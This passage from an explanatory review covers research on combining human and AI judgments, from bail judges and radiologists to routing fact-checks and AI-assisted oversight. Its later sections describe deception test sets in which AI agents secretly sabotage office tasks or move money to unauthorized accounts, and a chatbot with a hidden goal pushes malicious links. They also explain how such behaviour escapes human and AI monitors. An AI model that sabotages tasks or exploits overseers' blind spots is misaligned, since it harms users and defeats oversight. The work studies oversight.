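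The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with people's unaided judgments in about a third of cases. Only the AI was right in about 21% of all cases, and only the person in about 13%. People switched to the AI's answer just 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and they were right.

These figures fit directly into the accounting for yes-or-no judgments set out earlier. Out of every 100 cases:

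gain over the person = 21 × 0.34 − 13 × 0.20 ≈ 4.5

gain over the AI = 13 × 0.80 − 21 × 0.66 ≈ −3.5

With the advice, people gained about 7 correct answers and lost between 2 and 3. But they rejected about 14 of the AI's correct answers along with about 10 incorrect ones. Only 43% of their overrides were right, and they needed half to be right to match the AI.

To match the AI while still accepting 20% of incorrect advice, people would have to accept at least 50.5% of correct advice instead of 34%, which means rejecting no more than 10.4 of the 21 correct answers. Their discrimination (d′) would have to double, from about 0.43 to 0.85.

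They could also do better without improving at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, by accepting much more of both. If their d′ stayed at 0.43, they would do best by accepting about 91% of correct advice and 82% of incorrect advice, and would then beat the AI by about half a point. But they would override the AI in only about 4% of cases, compared with 24% now, so most of the value of having an overseer would depend on a few decisions that were right only slightly more often than wrong.

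These figures are calculated from rounded averages, and results vary widely between tasks. The acceptance rates are also partly inferred, because in four of the ten datasets different people worked with and without advice, so individual changes of mind were not recorded. For those datasets, Berger and colleagues estimated acceptance by comparing the two groups' answers. They counted it as zero when the unaided group had unanimously agreed with the AI or when advised people had moved away from its answer. Counting the unanimous cases as zero probably understates how readily people accepted advice. Another set of their estimates, which compares accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and wrong, implies a gain over unaided people of only about 3 points instead of 4.5, so the size of the result is less certain than its direction.

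Berger and colleagues conclude that people are both too poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take advice, but that the relative importance of these problems differs by task. On the hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so deferring more would have helped a great deal. On the book reviews, unaided people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People already had little bias for or against the AI's advice on that task, so only a large improvement in telling good advice from bad would have made much difference.

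### Letting a second person settle disagreements

People respond poorly to advice that contradicts them, so Berger and colleagues propose not showing it to them. In their procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

The researchers tested this by recombining judgments that people had already made without AI help, using every possible pair of people for each case. Across the ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, but in four of them the interval for the difference included zero. It required a second human judgment in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the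 improvement may come from using more people rather than from hiding the AI's answer.

The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, twice the rate at which advised people accepted its correct answers. But the second person also sided with it in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong. The table shows the earlier calculation repeated with these rates.

| How disagreements end | Correct AI answers accepted | Incorrect AI answers accepted | Gain over the person (points) | Gain over the AI (points) |
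|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | +4.5 | −3.5 |
| Same discrimination, best leaning | 91% | 82% | +8.5 | +0.5 |
| Second person decides without seeing it | 71% | 53% | +8.0 | 0.0 |

The second person's choices correspond to a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of people who saw the advice. The procedure seems to work mainly by getting more of the AI's answers accepted, most of which are right. It corrects people's excessive attachment to their own answers but doesn't make them much better at spotting the AI's errors.

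When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people alone, which is a serious weakness for oversight. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure beat advised people by 10.4 points. If letting an AI's error stand is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer, giving people the advice is the better choice on these figures. In about 10% of cases, the first person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, so no one else reviewed it.

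### When the second opinion beats the AI

Under this procedure, the final answer differs from the AI's only when two people independently contradict it. The procedure therefore beats the AI if, in such cases, the people are right more often than the AI. If each person is right with probability p and everyone's errors are independent, that requires

AI accuracy < p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The right-hand side is the probability that two people who agree are both right. If people are right 70% of the time, the procedure beats any AI that is less than about 84% accurate. With the accuracies from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, the procedure would be 89.2% accurate, slightly above the AI's 87.7%.

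Real errors are unlikely to be so independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure in six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting, and found it consistently less accurate than the AI alone. In five of the six, people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the AI's. A second person who tends to make the same mistakes as the first adds little evidence against the AI.

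The procedure did much better against an all-human process, beating a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. An organization that already collects two or three human opinions, as many breast-screening programs do, could save work and gain accuracy even if its reviewers never beat the AI.

Choosing an accurate second person also helps. In Berger and colleagues' ten-dataset study, the least accurate third of people scored 17 points higher than with AI advice when someone from the most accurate third settled their disagreements. The most accurate people scored 2.9 points lower when someone from the least accurate third settled theirs. The best reviewers are therefore most useful as tie-breakers, a role in which they also see fewer cases.

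Designers can also change which errors the procedure lets through. A cancer-detection model usually produces a probability, and a threshold turns that probability into "malignant" or "benign". A lower threshold makes the model flag more cases, and two people must both judge a flagged case benign to clear it. At the extreme, the model flags everything, so one person's suspicion is enough to classify a lesion as malignant. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but produces more false alarms, and people don't have to change how they judge.

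### Whether explanations helped

Developers often add explanations to an AI's advice, hoping people will notice faulty reasoning. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected whether pairs beat both members. In the 2026 synthesis, pairs whose AI gave explanations improved more on people working alone, but this may only be because people accepted more of the AI's advice.

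Berger and colleagues compared their procedure with 16 experimental conditions that involved explanations. It was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. That result is a little less impressive than it seems, because in three of the 11 people saw highlighted words or examples but not the AI's answer. Explanations had no consistent effect on people's discrimination or on how much advice they took. Dermatologists were no more accurate when they saw the AI's reasons than when they saw only its diagnosis.

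All three of the procedure's losses came from the hotel reviews. People were right about these only 51% of the time, so asking a second person to settle a disagreement was little better than tossing a coin, and the AI would have been right far more often. The procedure's worst loss, by 6 points, was to advice that came with a statement of the AI's accuracy. On the same reviews, the procedure beat plain advice by 6.6 points. The statement therefore seems to have improved people's accuracy by more than 12 points, probably by persuading them to defer more. When people have almost no ability at a task, telling them how accurate the AI is can help more than giving them its reasons.

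Explanations may be more useful when people can find out whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers in any condition. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. With explanations but no feedback, pairs scored 0.31 below the better member. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, although the interval for that estimate ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

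This result fits Li and Steyvers's finding that people learned to interpret an AI's confidence once they had immediate feedback. But the result comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 of the 370 comparisons combined explanations with feedback. The pooled losses may partly reflect how little chance participants had to learn. Overseers in real work often have even less chance, because they may find out the correct answer months later or never.

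## Studies of professionals who can override an algorithm

Many of the participants in these experiments were students or online workers with little at stake. Radiologists, judges and bankers have years of training, answer for their decisions and often have information that the algorithm doesn't, so they might weight its advice better. On average, radiologists and judges don't seem to do so. But individuals differ widely, and a minority of judges improve on the algorithm by overriding it.

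### Radiologists with an AI's second opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. For some patients, the radiologists also saw an AI's probability for each condition, the clinical history (such as lab results and the treating doctor's notes), or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not receive the clinical history. The researchers scored every diagnosis against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

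By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The predictions did influence the radiologists, bringing their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. This improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects canceled out. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

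To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal decision-maker. They worked with odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and fitted this equation:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times likelier its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. The ideal decision-maker has b = d = 1. In the version that fitted best, the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist starts at 20%, and the AI's prediction is four times likelier if the condition is present. If that evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, the right answer is 50%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would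 stop at about 30%. (The 0.26 applies to log odds, so it isn't comparable with the weight of advice in studies of numerical estimates.)

The AI made some diagnoses worse because radiologists, besides underweighting its predictions, treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone can't explain the worse diagnoses. A radiologist who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes should, on the evidence available, change for the better.

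In a hypothetical case, a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence becomes more confident that the condition is present, because 30% is well above 10%. But the AI has analyzed the same shadow. If it usually gives such shadows a much higher probability, its 30% is a reason to become less confident. Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion, and here ignoring the overlap also moves the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction.

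Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of cases, radiologists who treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own assessment would adjust that assessment in the wrong direction. The AI's predictions did make radiologists less accurate in those cases. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct their tendency to give it too little weight, but would also move them further in the wrong direction in those cases.

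### Dividing the cases instead

If radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgment badly, a hospital may do better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases for one condition, airspace opacity, based on the AI's prediction for each case. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. When a miss cost less than $100, the AI decided almost every case. When a miss cost so much that only accuracy mattered, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without seeing the AI's prediction. This last division was more accurate than having radiologists read every case, with or without the AI, and took about half as much of their time.

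An ideal decision-maker would use the AI's prediction in far more cases, so the result depends on the radiologists' errors and could change if training corrected them. The AI also dates from 2019, and the radiologists knew that the patients were past cases. An alternative is to offer advice only when it is likely to help. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) design an advisor that learns an expert's strengths and how the expert tends to respond to advice. It gives no advice when the expected benefit doesn't justify the time the expert would spend on a disagreement. They tested it on simulated experts, so we don't yet know whether real ones would benefit.

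Results also varied among radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the same experiment across 15 findings instead of the two broad ones in the main analysis. Radiologists who were less accurate without the AI gained more from it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation on this measure of calibration. That makes sense if knowing when to doubt their own judgment helps radiologists decide when to switch to the AI's. But the link weakened under some other measures of calibration, and it doesn't show that training people in calibration would help.

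### What happens in a working hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, which can be fatal. Their hospital system began introducing an AI detector in 2019. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then leveled off.

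Agreement rates can't show whether radiologists learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking it. Even the same rejection rate can have different causes. Radiologists who moved their cursor over only 8% of the AI's alerts accepted 81% of its positive findings, as did those who moved it over 45% of alerts. Those who moved it over about a quarter accepted 91%. The 8% group may have been ignoring the AI, while the 45% group may have been examining it closely. Wolczynski and colleagues describe an earlier field study in which radiologists in two of three departments disregarded the AI's findings because they found it so tiring to reconcile them with their own.

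### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help professionals in practice comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would read, and it helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

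Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, and standard screening detected 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers were found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Those rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The extra 1.4 is much larger than the drop of 0.2 in cancers found between screenings, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

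The trial tested a whole workflow, so it can't show how radiologists should weight the AI's advice. The AI changed both how many people read each mammogram and what they saw, and no group received only one of these changes. The same result could come from radiologists who accepted nearly everything the AI marked or from radiologists who skillfully rejected its mistakes. The trial also had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't establish complementarity. It does show that an organization can benefit from AI without first working out how individuals should weight its advice, partly by using the AI to direct human attention.

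### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants or jail them until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

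A judge may override the algorithm in some cases only because they prefer to release more or fewer people than its designers did. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

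By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. These are shares of judges, not of overrides. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although this estimate has a wide margin of error.

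The algorithm that outperformed the judges was a simple points system. The study's data end in early 2020, but its conclusions held up through review. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same shares of judges doing better and worse than the algorithm.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The comparison is difficult because the algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, and nobody can know whether they would have come to court. Using only the defendants who were released would be unfair to a good judge. If the judge has sound reasons for detaining certain defendants with low scores, the low-scoring defendants who are released will be safer than low-scoring defendants as a whole, which makes the algorithm look better than it is.

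The result depends heavily on what one assumes about the detained defendants. If anywhere from none to all of them could have got into trouble had they been released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by relying on the court's roughly random assignment of judges to cases within each shift. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. In a more cautious version, they extended the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. They still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

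The medical studies have the same problem. In the blood-clot study, only 3.8% of patients whose first scan involved the AI had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot despite the AI's negative result, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Agarwal and colleagues had specialists judge every case, so no outcomes were missing, but a radiologist who was right when the specialists were wrong would score lower. The mammography trial could count missed cancers because many are found later, regardless of what the radiologists decided.

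### When private information helps

The best reason to override an algorithm is having information it wasn't given. The radiologists did better when they had clinical histories, which shows that such information can be valuable. Such information also makes overrides hard to judge from records, because two patients with identical data may have looked different to the doctor.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the information available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model, which suggests that they also used relevant information that it lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so whatever else they used seems to have been mostly noise.

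Judges usually decided before the hearing, relying on a written report that contained much of this information. The report could mention homelessness or signs of mental illness, which the algorithm didn't use. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address and too little on warnings that court staff had added. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

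The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a judge's override rate is a poor guide to skill. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill either, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the "better" group included any judge with more than about a 10% chance of beating the algorithm.

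Judges' skill persisted over time. Those who did one percentage point worse relative to the algorithm early on did about 0.7 points worse later, on average. An organization that records outcomes might therefore learn whose overrides to trust, although this study's estimates were too imprecise to grade individual judges reliably.

### Public pressure and a human signature

Judges don't seem to get better at choosing which recommendations to reject when the stakes are higher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves, since they could easily be blamed if someone they released against the algorithm's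 advice committed a crime. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which studied another set of bail decisions, is consistent with this explanation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because they changed the consequences of such decisions for the judge.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large European savings bank. Customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. In that respect the bankers did better than most of the judges, but that alone doesn't amount to complementarity.

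The customers also had to decide how much weight to give advice, and they followed it more closely when a banker had taken part. Yang and colleagues found that this was because the banker's involvement made the advice more appealing emotionally, not because customers expected the banker and the AI to give better advice together. A human signature could therefore make people more willing to accept an AI's advice, whether good or bad, even when the signer has corrected nothing.

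## Experiments in which people check AI output with AI help

Doctors and judges use an algorithm's advice to decide about patients and defendants, whereas an overseer of AI uses one AI system's advice to judge what another has written or done. Jain and colleagues studied this directly in their fact-checking task and found a way for people and AI together to do better than either alone. Later experiments on other tasks have been much less successful.

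### The fact-checking task

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, a user asked why some lakes are green, and the rater had to judge a sentence about nutrients that feed algae. Three people specially trained in fact-checking had already labeled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI fact-checker broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes from the results, explained what the quotes implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. Because these steps were separate, the researchers could show raters the output of some and hide the rest.

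The raters were online workers with no particular skill at fact-checking, though they could search the web too. In the first round, 475 of them worked without AI help. Individual raters were 75.1% accurate. Taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%, still well below the AI's 87.7%.

### Sending people the sentences the AI is unsure about

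Jain and colleagues then tried confidence-based routing. They kept the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the raters' majority verdict. The raters decided 280 sentences this way, about 15% of the total. On those sentences, their majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so routing produced about 30 more correct verdicts. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is better than either people or the AI alone.

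Routing worked because the AI's accuracy fell much further than people's on the sentences it was unsure about. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the other sentences, so its accuracy fell by more than 30 points. The accuracy of the raters' majority fell from about 82% to 71%. Routing also uses far less human effort than the tie-breaker procedure, in which a person judges every case.

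The gain may be slightly overestimated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI's, so the improvement doesn't require that exact threshold. Part of the gain came from having several raters per sentence. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, and using one such person per sentence would have raised accuracy by about 1 point instead of 1.6.

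A more serious limitation for oversight is that routing does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and its confidence was above the threshold for about 125 of them, so those verdicts were final. Even if the raters had correctly judged all 280 sentences routed to them, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

### Evidence without a verdict

People were already better than the AI at checking these 280 sentences. An assistant that is wrong four times in ten could easily do more harm than good, so Jain and colleagues compared an unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. One group saw only search results, and another also saw the quotes the AI had selected as evidence. Others saw various combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw two opposing fact-checks, one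 for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", which is a simple form of debate. Each group had about 70 people, and the researchers warned everyone with an assistant that it could be wrong.

The table compares the unaided raters with two of the other groups.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
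| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they improved little overall. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved less when the AI was right, but did no worse when it was wrong. The quotes seem to have helped them judge the sentence, while a verdict mostly made raters agree with the AI. Adding a confidence score to the reasoning and verdicts didn't prevent over-reliance, and showing just a verdict and a confidence score also caused it. Raters who saw only a verdict did slightly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance.

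Neither search results alone nor the opposing fact-checks made a measurable difference. Raters may have ignored them. The opposing fact-checks contained twice as much text as any other version, and nobody had trained the AI to argue for both sides.

The best kind of help depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, showing reasoning and verdicts would beat showing evidence alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences, because routing had already removed the ones it judged most reliably. An organization that tested the two kinds of help on all 1,918 sentences might therefore pick the wrong one for the sentences people would receive.

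This also explains how a tool that shows verdicts can be useful elsewhere. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which people reviewed legal cases with help from an AI that was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most, and the gains from its correct recommendations outweighed the losses from its wrong ones.

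### How strong is the case for evidence alone?

The advantage of evidence over no help is only weakly established. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and only evidence made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a p-value this low by chance about 19% of the time. Raters who saw only evidence were also not measurably more accurate overall than those who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts. The harm from reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong is much better established (p < 0.001).

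The researchers also offered some new raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among these raters, those shown evidence were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for those without AI help, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still relied too much on the AI and did much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Effort seems to matter less if the verdict has already shaped how people look at the sentence.

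Raters who saw evidence also spent longer on each sentence than unaided raters, perhaps because they opened the sources. A designer should probably want that, but it means an organization has to pay for more of the raters' time to get the improvement.

### The 91.3% result, and what practice changed

To test routing and evidence together, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw search results and evidence. The majority verdict was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using that verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone.

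Evidence may explain only part of the last two points of improvement. To get enough ratings, the researchers had let people from the earlier rounds take part again, so many of the raters had practice that the original unaided raters lacked. In the next round, practiced raters without any AI help were individually right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the raters behind the 91.3% figure. Practice alone could therefore account for most of the improvement, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

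That next round was meant to test whether AI help still works once raters have experience. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The table shows overall accuracy when the majority verdict of these experienced raters replaced the AI's verdict on the 280 sentences.

| Help for practiced raters | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
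| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI, but evidence no longer helped. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

One reason to expect this is that better raters make fewer mistakes for the AI's verdict to correct and give more right answers for it to overturn. An organization that trains its raters well should therefore keep testing whether its assistant still helps them. It should also keep testing whether routing still helps, since a better AI could become more accurate than people on the sentences it is unsure about.

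When raters judged all the sentences themselves, they never did better than the AI, regardless of their practice or the help they had. They did better only on the sentences that routing selected for them.

### Does routing work on other tasks?

Jain then led a larger project to test whether these results hold beyond fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some questions tested specialist knowledge or logic, and others required searching the web or reading a long story. Three sources contained transcripts of AI systems, some of them deceptive, and raters had to decide whether the system was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. A group of 420 online workers answered without its help.

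The researchers dropped one source because the AI got nearly everything right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the confidence thresholds and tested routing on the other 952, which avoids the weakness in the earlier study. The AI was right on 68.9% of those, and the majority of raters on 49.9%. Routing was right on 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four questions, more than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

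Three of those four questions came from a set of factual questions that people could research online, the closest match to the original task. On that set, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost exactly the gain Jain and colleagues found. The fourth came from a set of graduate-level science questions on which the correct answer was always the first option. People picked the first option unusually often on that set, so the answer order may explain part of the gain there.

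To see why routing gained so little, it helps to sort the questions by who was right.

| Who was right | Share of questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 22.2% | 0.52 |

People could improve on the AI only in the third row, which contains 85 questions, a small share of the total. Always knowing whether to believe the person or the AI would still have raised accuracy by 8.9 points, more than five times the gain from routing in the fact-checking task. But routing sent only nine of those 85 questions to people.

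The AI's confidence was lower on average when the AI was wrong, but it was lowest on questions that nobody could answer. Sending people the questions the AI is least sure about therefore gives them many that they will also get wrong. Predicting where people will do better than the AI is harder than predicting where the AI will fail. Even the best confidence threshold for sending questions to people, chosen with hindsight, would have gained only 0.6 points.

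On the deception transcripts, confidence predicted the AI's errors no better than chance. People also had the most to contribute there. The three deception sources made up 19% of the test questions but a third of the questions that only people got right. One of these sources consists of records of AI agents carrying out an ordinary office task, sometimes while secretly sabotaging it. The AI was right on 57.8% of these records. Always knowing whether to believe the AI or the person would have raised that to 79.7%, but routing did not improve it.

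Xu and colleagues read the transcripts on which people and the AI disagreed, and found that the two tended to notice different things. In one set of transcripts, where a chatbot with a hidden goal posed as a tutor, people noticed when it steered the conversation toward getting a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. In the sabotage transcripts, people recognized familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI caught wrong amounts in routine payments. A system could therefore send possible manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI. But the researchers found these patterns in a small number of transcripts after seeing the results, so the patterns still need to be tested on new transcripts.

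Several groups are working on better ways to decide whether a person or an AI should answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studies both a router trained to make that decision and confidence estimates from probes, small models that read an AI's internal activity. Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by researchers who left Google DeepMind, plans to start by combining people and AI into better judges.

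### Showing people the AI's two best guesses

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was unsure. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own. Showing two answers might keep people from treating either as the final answer. On the 122 test questions in this part of the study, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

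Most of the improvement came from questions that the AI had answered correctly on its own. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on those questions and from 19.3% to 24.6% on the others, though the second increase could be due to chance. People followed one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It isn't over-reliance by the standard that Jain and colleagues used, because people did no worse with the help than without it when the AI was wrong. Any useful advisor helps more when it is right. Still, people gained mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers, and the help did not make them much better at correcting its mistakes.

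However, on 15 of the 191 questions in the full set, neither suggestion was correct, and the majority answered wrongly where an unaided majority had been right. This often happened on tedious questions, such as long chains of true-or-false logic, where a careful person could find the answer but a suggestion offered a shortcut. On another 24 questions, one suggestion was correct and led the majority to the right answer. Many of these required reading a long text, and the suggestion showed people what to look for. So a suggestion seems to help when people can check it faster than they could find the answer themselves, and to hurt when checking it takes as much work as answering the question.

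### Why splitting up the task failed on deception

In the second kind of help, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answered them. It flagged about a fifth of these for a person to answer because its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers into a final one. This resembles routing, but it happens within a single question.

The method suits questions that consist of separate facts, such as which year an event happened and who won an election that year. On 20 of these questions, it got 55% right, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. It also raised accuracy on questions about long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people contributed almost nothing to that result, because the AI answered almost all the smaller questions itself and was just as accurate alone.

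The method got all 17 deception test cases wrong. The AI had broken the topic of each conversation into smaller questions and left out the one the rater was supposed to answer. In one transcript, a tutor talks about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorized account. The AI produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered them all confidently, but none was about whether the agent was acting suspiciously. Guessing would have got about half the transcripts right, so the final answers probably didn't address that question either.

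Better instructions might fix this failure. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI to check, for each part of a transcript, whether the system's behavior fits its stated goal. But the failure also shows a general risk of letting an AI prepare an overseer's work. If the AI decides what the overseer looks at, the overseer can weigh every piece of advice sensibly and still miss the problem.

### People who know the AI is usually right

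In the experiments so far, raters saw an assistant's work on each case but had little idea how often it was right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that the AI was usually but not always correct. This is closer to the position of a real overseer, who usually knows that the system is capable. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs.

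In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options, and the AI's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. People first answered alone, then questioned the AI for as long as they liked and answered again. They were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation. If they had always accepted the AI's direct answer, they would have been right 75% of the time.

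Half of these people also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups didn't differ measurably in how much they improved. But on the questions that the AI got wrong, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate.

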